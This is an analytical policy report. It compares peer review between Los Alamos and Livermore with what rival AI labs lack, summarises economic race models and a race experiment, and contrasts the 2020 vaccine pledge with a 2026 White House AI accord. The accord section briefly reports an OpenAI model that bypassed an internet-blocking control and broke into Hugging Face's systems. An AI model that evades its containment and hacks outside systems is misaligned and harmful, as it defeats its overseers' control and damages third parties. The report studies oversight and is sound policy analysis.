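Government ownership of warhead designs removed the main obstacle to sharing them. The University of California ran both laboratories under contract for more than 50 years, but it did not own the designs and could not sell them. Makers of the Tomahawk missile, by contrast, had to negotiate licences and fees before they taught a rival to build their parts. For warheads, the U.S. Code calls for arrangements that give each weapons laboratory "full and complete access to all weapons data" so that it can review the others' work.

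The staff also had less to lose by sharing. They earned salaries and had no financial stake in a product, so explaining a design to a rival did not reduce the value of anything they owned. A team could still lose prestige, interesting work and part of its future budget if a rival won a competition.

Ownership made sharing possible, but the weapons laboratories shared much less while they were competing hard. They shared results when a test failed, and Los Alamos once showed that Livermore's design for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb would not work. But reviews between them were less frequent and less formal than they are today. Regular review grew after 1992, when designers could no longer find their mistakes by testing. The military also stopped asking for new warheads, and as of a 2015 National Academies report, there had been no full design competition since then. So the best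 evidence that these rivals can check each other comes from a period when they had little to compete for.

### How a warhead's annual assessment works

Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must report on whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether any problem can be resolved only by a nuclear test. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes a process that took about 14 months. The table combines its account with the National Academies' description of the reviews of each other's work that Los Alamos and Livermore began in 2008.

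| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on one warhead | Staff of the weapons laboratory responsible for it, with Sandia | The other weapons laboratories, the military and the Energy Department, which all review drafts |
| Independent assessment | A team from the rival weapons laboratory | The director responsible for the warhead, whose own designers respond to it |
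| "Red team" report, which challenges the technical reports | Experts from all three weapons laboratories | The director; senior weapons managers at Los Alamos, and staff more widely at Livermore and Sandia |
| Director's report | The director | The secretaries of energy and defence, the President and Congress |

Each year, staff choose some weapons at random, take them apart and test the components. They then calculate how far each critical part is from the point of failure (the margin) and how wrong that calculation could be (the uncertainty). The margin has to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

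The rival's team repeats the analysis with its own computer programs and physics models. Suppose a part must deliver 100 units of energy for the warhead to work. The home team calculates 120, give or take 5, so the margin of 20 is four times the uncertainty. The rival's team calculates 108, give or take 5, so its margin is 1.6 times the uncertainty. Neither team predicts a failure, but their ranges don't overlap, so at least one team has probably been too confident in its model. The two teams then look for the cause of the difference.

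Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure, and each based its predictions on its own view. They compared both approaches closely with the data and settled some of the disagreements, which made their predictions of how warheads perform less uncertain.

Red team members can interview any employee without telling managers first, and some are retired, which gives them more independence. But when GAO examined the teams, they had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they had to rely on questioning the people who had done the work.

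The Energy Department also tried to prevent the weapons laboratories from using the assessments to ask for money. It instructed staff not to use the technical reports to campaign for new facilities or upgrades.

### What happens when someone disagrees

The U.S. Code requires each laboratory director's report to summarise the findings of the red team and of any official team from the rival weapons laboratory. The secretaries of energy and defence may add comments, but they must send the report to the President "without change", and the President must forward it to Congress.

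The summary of the 2005 assessment, sent to the President and Congress, reported that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate. It also reported that the directors disagreed with the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for using the weapons, about the long-term need for nuclear tests.

Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the head of a weapons laboratory to report a serious difficulty with a weapon as soon as practicable, without waiting for the annual report. The Energy Department then has 10 days to send the laboratory's report to Congress and the President.

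The law also forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to punish or restrain a director for giving a professional view to the President or Congress. Congress re-enacted this protection in December 2025, in the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*. A protection like this would have helped with one of the failures before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision never heard about Thiokol's objection. It would have helped Thiokol's engineers less, because it covers directors and members of a senior government council, not their staff. If managers at a weapons laboratory reject an engineer's warning, the engineer depends on the red team to hear about it and pass it on.

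### What the reviews find and what they miss

Each weapons laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, about half of them entirely internal. A National Academies committee found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and no clear case in which one had missed a problem. The committee thought the most important benefit might come before the review, because designers often find their own mistakes while preparing to face expert critics.

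The absence of known misses offers only limited reassurance, because without nuclear tests a fault that escaped both the designers and the reviewers could remain hidden for decades. The reviews also have no effect if the customer ignores them, and in some cases the Air Force or Navy chose not to make the changes that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of the cost.

Outside reviewers sometimes found errors that in-house reviews had missed. One reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a Sandia safety device. The National Academies warned that reviewers may be too close to a technology to see its weaknesses. Some observers also feared that Los Alamos and Livermore would lose their independence as staff moved between them and they shared more computer programs, which could eventually lead both laboratories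 to make the same mistakes.

Reviews became much less friendly when a contract depended on them. In the mid-2000s the two laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new warhead meant to be easier to build and maintain. Each team had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting attended by Pentagon and Energy Department officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it also caused resentment between them and mistrust of the Energy Department that still existed in 2015. The government chose Livermore's design in March 2007 (World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead*), but Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype.

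The annual reviews avoid this because they do not affect funding. The rival's team reports only to the director who asked for its opinion. Current and former directors told the committee that the reviews work because there is "no winner and no loser". After the replacement warhead dispute, the committee recommended that competitors be able to review each other's designs and answer criticism privately before officials see the results.

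The Air Force could use engine failures to divide its orders because it counted the failures itself. A buyer that wants to reward safety will find it harder to base awards on a rival's expert opinion, since a reviewer who can win work by finding faults has a reason to exaggerate them, and the team under review has a reason to hide them. The buyer may therefore do better to base awards on what it can measure, and to use rivals' reviews only to find and fix problems.

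Rival laboratories can also misjudge each other's work. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists concluded that Los Alamos's W88 warhead was unsafe and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reported that Livermore was mistaken and that Los Alamos took the judgement as "a slap in the face". The magazine also quoted Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, as saying that people at Los Alamos were his best source on the problems of a large laser at Livermore.

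Los Alamos and Livermore review each other every year, so each could go easy on the other in the hope of gentle treatment in return, much as two bidders can keep prices high without an agreement. There is no direct evidence that they do this. The head of Strategic Command has a separate panel of advisers, many of them retired specialists, which makes it harder for the two laboratories to hide a problem together.

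### Cutting the contractor's fee for safety failures

The annual assessment covers the warheads but not how a site packs its waste or protects classified information. The Energy Department polices those partly through the contractor's pay. It reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which it can cut after a safety or security failure under a standard clause called "Conditional Payment of Fee". The least serious failures can cost the contractor up to 10% of the fee for the period, more serious ones 11% to 25%, and the worst 26% to 100%. On a fee of $60 million, the worst kind of failure would cost at least $15.6 million.

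Officials must consider mitigating factors, including whether the contractor found the problem itself and how it responded. A contractor can therefore save money by reporting a fault early, although it would lose nothing if the fault never came to light. Thiokol's contract for the shuttle boosters included no comparable reward for a warning.

The Energy Department has withheld most of the fee for Los Alamos at least twice. In July 2004 the director stopped nearly all work there after a laser injured an intern's eye and two computer disks of secret data appeared to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The department cut the University of California's fee for running the lab that year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from $121 million to $370 million, so the fee cut was less than 5% of even the lowest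 estimate.

The second case began in February 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground disposal site in New Mexico and released radiation. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the chemicals in the waste. The site stayed closed for almost three years. By 2014 a private company, Los Alamos National Security, was running the laboratory. The department paid it about $6 million of a possible $63 million for the year and took back a one-year contract extension that the company had already earned.

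Lasting improvement is hard to find after either penalty. Los Alamos National Security took over in June 2006, with a much larger possible fee. The government had announced the competition for the contract in 2003, before the shutdown. In October 2006, police found secret documents from Los Alamos in a former contract worker's home. In 2013 the director suspended work at the plutonium facility because of weaknesses in the rules for preventing an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and the waste accident followed less than a year later. In 2017, staff sent small amounts of nuclear material by air, although the rules required them to use the road. A new contractor took over in 2018.

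The penalties may still have had some effect, since the later failures were of different kinds and nobody knows how many others the contractors prevented. But the 2004 penalty was small for an institution with a budget of about $2 billion a year, and the university that lost the money did not run Los Alamos mainly for profit. The 2014 penalty was much more serious for a company whose only business was running the site. Both penalties took money from the contractor but did not change the budgets and deadlines of the people who packed drums or handled secret files.

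Tight control through contracts can also have drawbacks. According to a critique in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12*, officials focused on whether the weapons laboratories complied with their contracts instead of on results, and a risk-averse culture raised costs and discouraged innovation. A contractor that fears a penalty can spend money documenting its compliance without making an accident any less likely.

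### What a private AI lab lacks

The US government owns the warheads that Los Alamos and Livermore review, but it does not own ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. A model's parameters and training methods are among an AI developer's most valuable property. If Google's engineers had the kind of access to Claude that Livermore has to Los Alamos's warheads, they could learn how to build a better competing model. Many employees of AI developers also own shares in their company, so helping a rival could cost them money.

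Private AI labs also have many customers besides the government. A weapons laboratory that finds a fault in its rival's warhead can tell only a few people with security clearances, and can gain little more than some future government work. An AI lab that finds a serious fault in a rival's model could use it to win business around the world. The lab under review would therefore want strict limits on what the reviewer could see and say, and those limits would make the review less useful.

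AI labs can still do some checking of each other's models without full access, because a reviewer can learn a lot from a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models in 2025. Such tests can uncover bad behaviour, but they reveal less about causes than the weapons laboratories' reviews, which compare designs, test data and calculations. They may also miss faults that both labs' models share, since AI labs' methods are much more alike than those of Los Alamos and Livermore were meant to be.

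The Pentagon owns its test data and can keep records of how models fail on its networks. It could pay one AI developer to use those records to look for faults in another's model, with the results going to an official who plays no part in awarding contracts. This would copy the private, low-stakes part of the weapons laboratories' reviews without requiring any developer to hand over its model. The two developers would still have to agree on what the reviewer could keep, and the Pentagon would need the power to make the reviewed developer respond to the findings.

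The fee penalty would be harder to copy. Los Alamos National Security lost about 90% of its possible fee for the year, but the Pentagon's payments make up too little of the AI labs' revenue for a similar cut to matter much.

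## Models and an experiment on AI races: what more competitors do to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster.

Economists have since built more detailed models, most of them in 2026. They disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, but mostly agree that competitors take less care when coming first matters more. The models consider a disaster that would ruin every competitor, as the loss of control over an advanced AI might, so they apply less well to a fault in one supplier's product, such as a wrong summary of an intelligence report. They also leave out government contracts, so any lesson for the Pentagon is an inference.

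### Sharing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

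In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The model implies that a government that divided a fixed supply of computing power among four labs instead of two would get faster but less safe development. The Pentagon's awards work differently, because the labs pay for most of their own computing power and each award adds very little to it.

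The firms can expect to gain from the race to AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number they can expect to lose, but they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −500 to every firm, and AGI has a 30% chance of being catastrophic whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it has an expected payoff of −150, so it does better by trying to win.

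AGI always arrives sooner if each firm has more to spend. The extra money can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put some of it into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies, including mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments to go slowly, can help in some conditions. Another is cautious public entry, in which the government sponsors an AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Paying several private labs is a different policy because it doesn't add a developer with a different aim. A public project would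 also be one more competitor, so it would probably help only if it stayed cautious after falling behind.

### How much danger a lab accepts to save a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but gives safety research less time to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of every lab.

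Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would cut the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*P*/(*P* + *NB*).

The symbols mean:

- *N* is the number of labs.
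- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the share of its value that a lab loses by finishing a month later, even if it has no rivals.
- *k* measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by *e*ᵏ.
- *P* is the value of the prize, which only one lab wins.
- *B* is the value that each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize.

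Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *k* at 0.075 and *P* at three times *B*. With three equal labs, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected value is *P*/3 + *B* = 2*B*. Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. This gain is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of its expected value, and avoiding a month's discount adds 0.25%, so the lab gives up 2.75% by waiting. But if it waits alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by waiting together. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the reduction from all three waiting would be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

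| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the same research effort for every lab, at the level that maximises their combined value. Some lab wins the prize however fast they all go, so going faster only brings the prize sooner. The trade-off is therefore between the whole hazard and the discount rate alone.

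These figures come from a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *k* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The 8.3% therefore indicates how much labs must care about winning if they race this fast and the danger is this great, and is not evidence that competition makes them race this fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figure for three labs falls to 1.7% a month.

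The effect of adding labs depends on another assumption. Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed, so each lab causes a smaller share of it as others join and has less reason to slow down. If each lab instead causes a fixed amount of hazard, the formula for Gan's scenario becomes

3*r* + 3*k*(1 − 1/*N*)*P*/(*P* + *NB*).

This gives about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each lab instead takes slightly more care as others join. The total danger still rose with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated, up to five labs, because there were more labs that could cause a catastrophe. A government that pays for several AI projects could face the same problem, with each supplier becoming more careful while the chance that at least one has an accident goes up.

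A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research effort to the common-rule level, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm, because in their model its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab leads its rivals to slow down only if *P*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times what each lab keeps without it. If it were worth less, the rivals would speed up.

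Sharing findings about capability would have a much larger effect. If every lab published them immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Why two rivals might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year before Polborn co-wrote the AGI paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. A single developer chooses fairly tight restrictions. Two rivals choose the loosest, and each additional competitor makes all of them more careful,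 provided that no competitor values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe.

The size of the effect depends on how decisive a small lead is. The table applies Polborn's formula to competitors whose gain from winning is a tenth of their loss from a catastrophe. A competitor whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time in the less decisive contest and 95% of the time in the more decisive one.

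| Competitors | Chance of catastrophe, less decisive contest | Chance of catastrophe, more decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

With two competitors, making the contest more decisive raises the danger about sixfold, while going from two competitors to four reduces it by only about a fifth. A buyer worried about recklessness would therefore gain more by reducing the reward for a narrow lead than by changing the number of suppliers.

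The two models give different results for adding competitors because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the least restricted technology, so a competitor that loosens its restrictions further than the others adds the full danger to its own future. Extra rivals leave that danger about the same but make a small improvement less likely to win. In Gan's main case, each lab causes a smaller part of the danger as others join, so it has less to lose from its own haste.

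Polborn's assumption is closer if the most reckless lab alone determines whether a catastrophe happens. A fixed hazard for each lab is probably more realistic if several models can each fail in their own way, as on the Pentagon's networks. Polborn's comparison is also limited to the safest outcome that rivals can sustain, but they can always end up in a worse one, where all of them are as reckless as possible because each expects the others to be.

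### When two firms can both hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. In their model, each firm can change speed at any time and respond to the other. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

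The outcome depends on how dangerous a permanent race would be compared with what the firms gain from it. In the table, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *a* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

| Danger of a permanent race | What the firms do |
|---|---|
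| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | They race, and cannot keep to the safety threshold for good |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a* | They may both race or both keep to the threshold |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | They can keep to the threshold, and always racing is no longer stable |

In one example, *g* is 0.5, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, 0.9, falls between them. If the firms started level at the threshold, each would earn about 16% more if both kept to it than if both raced. But a firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it raced too. Both firms could therefore race simply because each expected the other to.

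Greater danger, more patience and faster safety progress all make restraint easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Gan is less optimistic about safety research. In that scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they go faster, so it falls only to 66%.

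Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose each firm can see its rival's released models but learns about the rival's internal ones only after a delay. A firm could then race and build a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to the threshold only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high, they can do so however long the delay, because racing would be too dangerous even with a secret lead.

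The Pentagon may know more than the labs about which of them is ahead, because under its 2025 agreements four of them brief officials on where their technology is heading. It could reassure each lab that the others were not racing. But the labs would have to believe the Pentagon, and a buyer in a hurry for better models has a reason to let them think a rival is close behind.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

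Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or wait. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. A firm that waits can test its product privately, though the tests are imperfect, and can learn from its rival's release whether the rival's product is safe. AI firms use similar methods, so a failure by one suggests that the other's product may fail too.

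If the advantage of a head start is large, both firms may release earlier than is in their joint interest. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a firm gains most from a head start when both products turn out to be safe, and that happens more often when the products are alike. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

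The opposite problem can arise when private tests are poor. Each firm would like the other to take the risk and reveal whether the technology works, so one or both may wait even when both releasing would be better for them jointly. If the technology is very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases it, which is also best for them jointly.

Both incentives could exist on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Google had the platform to itself for almost nine months, the kind of first-mover advantage that encourages early release. If officials passed on what they learned from Gemini's failures, OpenAI and xAI would have had a reason to let Google go first. A buyer could offset the incentive to wait by paying one supplier extra to run a small early trial, in return for permission to share the results.

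Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This assumption is reasonable for a tool that fills in travel forms, but less reasonable for a model that has already given an attacker instructions or helped choose a target.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

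The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied for first split it. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

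Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each earn about 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Unsafe development was therefore a sensible choice for both players in the 10% group, but it greatly reduced their expected earnings in the other two.

The main predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. Players chose unsafe development more often in the 10% group, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results.

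The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. If a rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In a further analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and this could have been chance (p = 0.057).

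The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice, and then only barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

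Every participant had one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks with one rival than with none, or with three than with one. An unsafe choice risked only the player's own earnings, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone. The players were members of the public in a short game, with no engineers to consult or reputation to protect.

The copying result is still relevant to government suppliers, because a lab that believes its rivals have shortened their tests may shorten its own even when the penalty for failure is unchanged. A buyer could weaken that pressure by showing all its suppliers which tests each of them had completed.

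### What a government contract would change

A contract could affect several terms in Gan's formula. The table starts with three labs that need an 8.3% cut in hazard to accept a month's delay, then changes one thing at a time. A higher percentage means labs are more willing to accept danger for speed.

| What the government does | Change in the formula | Cut in hazard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the prize for winning | *P* doubles | 10.8% |
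| Brings a fourth lab into the race | *N* rises from 3 to 4 | 10.6% |
| Doubles what every lab keeps, whoever wins | *B* doubles | 5.8% |
| Halves the benefit of a head start | *k* halves | 4.5% |

A winner-take-all award raises *P*. The Pentagon's 2025 awards did little to raise it, because all four labs got the same ceiling and the same first payment. The larger prize is probably something later, such as being the first model that 1.7 million users learn to work with. Approving several models for a network on the same day would reduce *k*, because a lab would gain nothing from being ready a month early.

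Funding another supplier raises *N* only if that supplier would not have been in the race otherwise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were already competing for commercial customers before the Pentagon paid them. The Pentagon's agreement with Reflection, which had not yet released a model, comes closer to adding a competitor. Gan and Polborn differ most on whether an extra competitor makes the others less careful.

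Paying suppliers whatever order they finish in raises *B*, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) expresses a similar idea through "enmity", a term from the 2016 race model for how much a firm minds a rival winning. If winning is worth 1 and there are four equal firms with enmity *e*, avoiding a disaster is worth 1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − *e*) to each firm. This comes to 0.25 when *e* is 1, because losing is then as bad as a disaster. If the losers also got plenty of work, *e* might be 0.2. Avoiding a disaster would then be worth 0.85, giving each firm more than three times as much reason to prevent one.

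The timing of payment also matters, because *B* is money that a lab would lose in a catastrophe. It includes payment promised for future work but not fees already received. Guaranteed work has the same drawback as it did with missile makers, because a supplier sure of its share has less reason to compete on the kinds of safety that the buyer can see.

Making suppliers pay for harm is another way to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms release AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. In that model, well-designed private liability deters unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is human extinction, which would leave nobody to collect damages. Smaller disasters come from the same failures that could cause extinction, so a firm that fears liability for them is also more careful about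 the worst outcome.

An award the size of the Pentagon's would barely change the formula's result. Suppose the commercial prize is worth $300 billion and each lab would keep $100 billion without it. Adding a $200 million award to the prize would raise the 8.3% in the formula by less than 0.003 of a percentage point.

A contract can also pay for safety work directly. In Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs become safer at any given speed but also race faster, so the buyer would get less protection than it might expect. The same limit applies to safety audits that leave each lab free to choose its speed, including those in the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. If the labs devoted 25% of their computing power to safety and also followed a common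 rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

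## Rivals agreeing on safety: the 2020 vaccine pledge and the 2026 AI accord

In Gan's race model, labs are much safer when one rule binds them all. Rivals can try to agree on such a rule themselves. Nine vaccine makers made a joint promise about safety in September 2020, and six AI and chip companies made one in September 2026, in both cases while the US government was funding or courting them. An independent regulator backed the vaccine makers' promise, but none backs the AI companies' promise. Some of the AI companies' customers have also accused four labs of breaking antitrust law by supporting a slowdown.

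### The vaccine makers' promise

On 8 September 2020 the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published a joint pledge to seek approval or emergency authorisation for their COVID-19 vaccines only after phase 3 trials, which test a vaccine on thousands of people, had shown them to be safe and effective. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared that officials would approve one too early.

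The government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had agreed to fund or buy six vaccines from eight of these nine companies. Two vaccines used each of three technologies, so a flaw in one technology would not have ruined the whole programme.

Some of the contracts gave companies a direct reason to wait for good evidence. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised the vaccine and the companies had delivered the doses. Moderna's contract was less strict. The government had already paid for much of Moderna's research, and its August 2020 purchase agreement, worth up to $1.525 billion, included extra payments for timely delivery. But nobody could give Moderna's doses to the public until the FDA authorised them.

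The programme also paid companies to produce doses while their trials were still running, so that waiting for the results caused less delay. If a trial takes four months and making the first doses takes another four, doing one after the other takes eight months, and doing both at once takes four. The government could save four months without shortening the trial, although it would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed.

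The FDA decided how much evidence was enough. In June it said a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. In October it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House had delayed this requirement, and the FDA published it in papers for its outside advisers.

Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, with results from a trial of about 44,000 people, and received it on 11 December. Moderna's vaccine was authorised a week later, and the government bought more doses from both companies, so a company had little to gain from being a few days ahead.

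All nine companies kept their promise, but they might have done so anyway, because the FDA would probably have refused an application with no phase 3 results. Developers moved faster where regulators let them. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its phase 3 trial, and China gave vaccines to some groups of workers before trials had finished. The pledge may have helped most by protecting the FDA, which normally authorises a vaccine only when a company applies. Officials who wanted an early approval would have had to persuade both the FDA to lower its standard and a company to break a public promise.

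### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Four of them had held Pentagon awards for AI prototypes since 2025. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

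1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

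The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. She adds that existing controls sometimes fail. An OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The third and fourth layers may therefore add more than the first, since a board could learn from them that a control is weaker than managers believe.

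Warnings can also fail to reach the people who could act on them, a problem that contributed to the Challenger disaster. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff could help, though it would still belong to a company with a product to sell.

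The accord has no penalties or deadlines. It also does not limit how fast the companies develop new models, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

| | Vaccine pledge, 2020 | AI accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the product is safe enough | The FDA | The company that made it |
| Who receives the evidence | The FDA and its outside advisers | A committee of the company's own board |
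| Can a company sell the product without passing? | No | Yes |
| Effect on government payments | Pfizer's depended on FDA authorisation | None |
| Effect on speed | No application before phase 3 results | None |

Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the accord's four layers gives one company the right to inspect another, whereas Los Alamos and Livermore inspect each other's warheads. A company that hired a lenient auditor would probably face little more than criticism, and its rivals might not find out.

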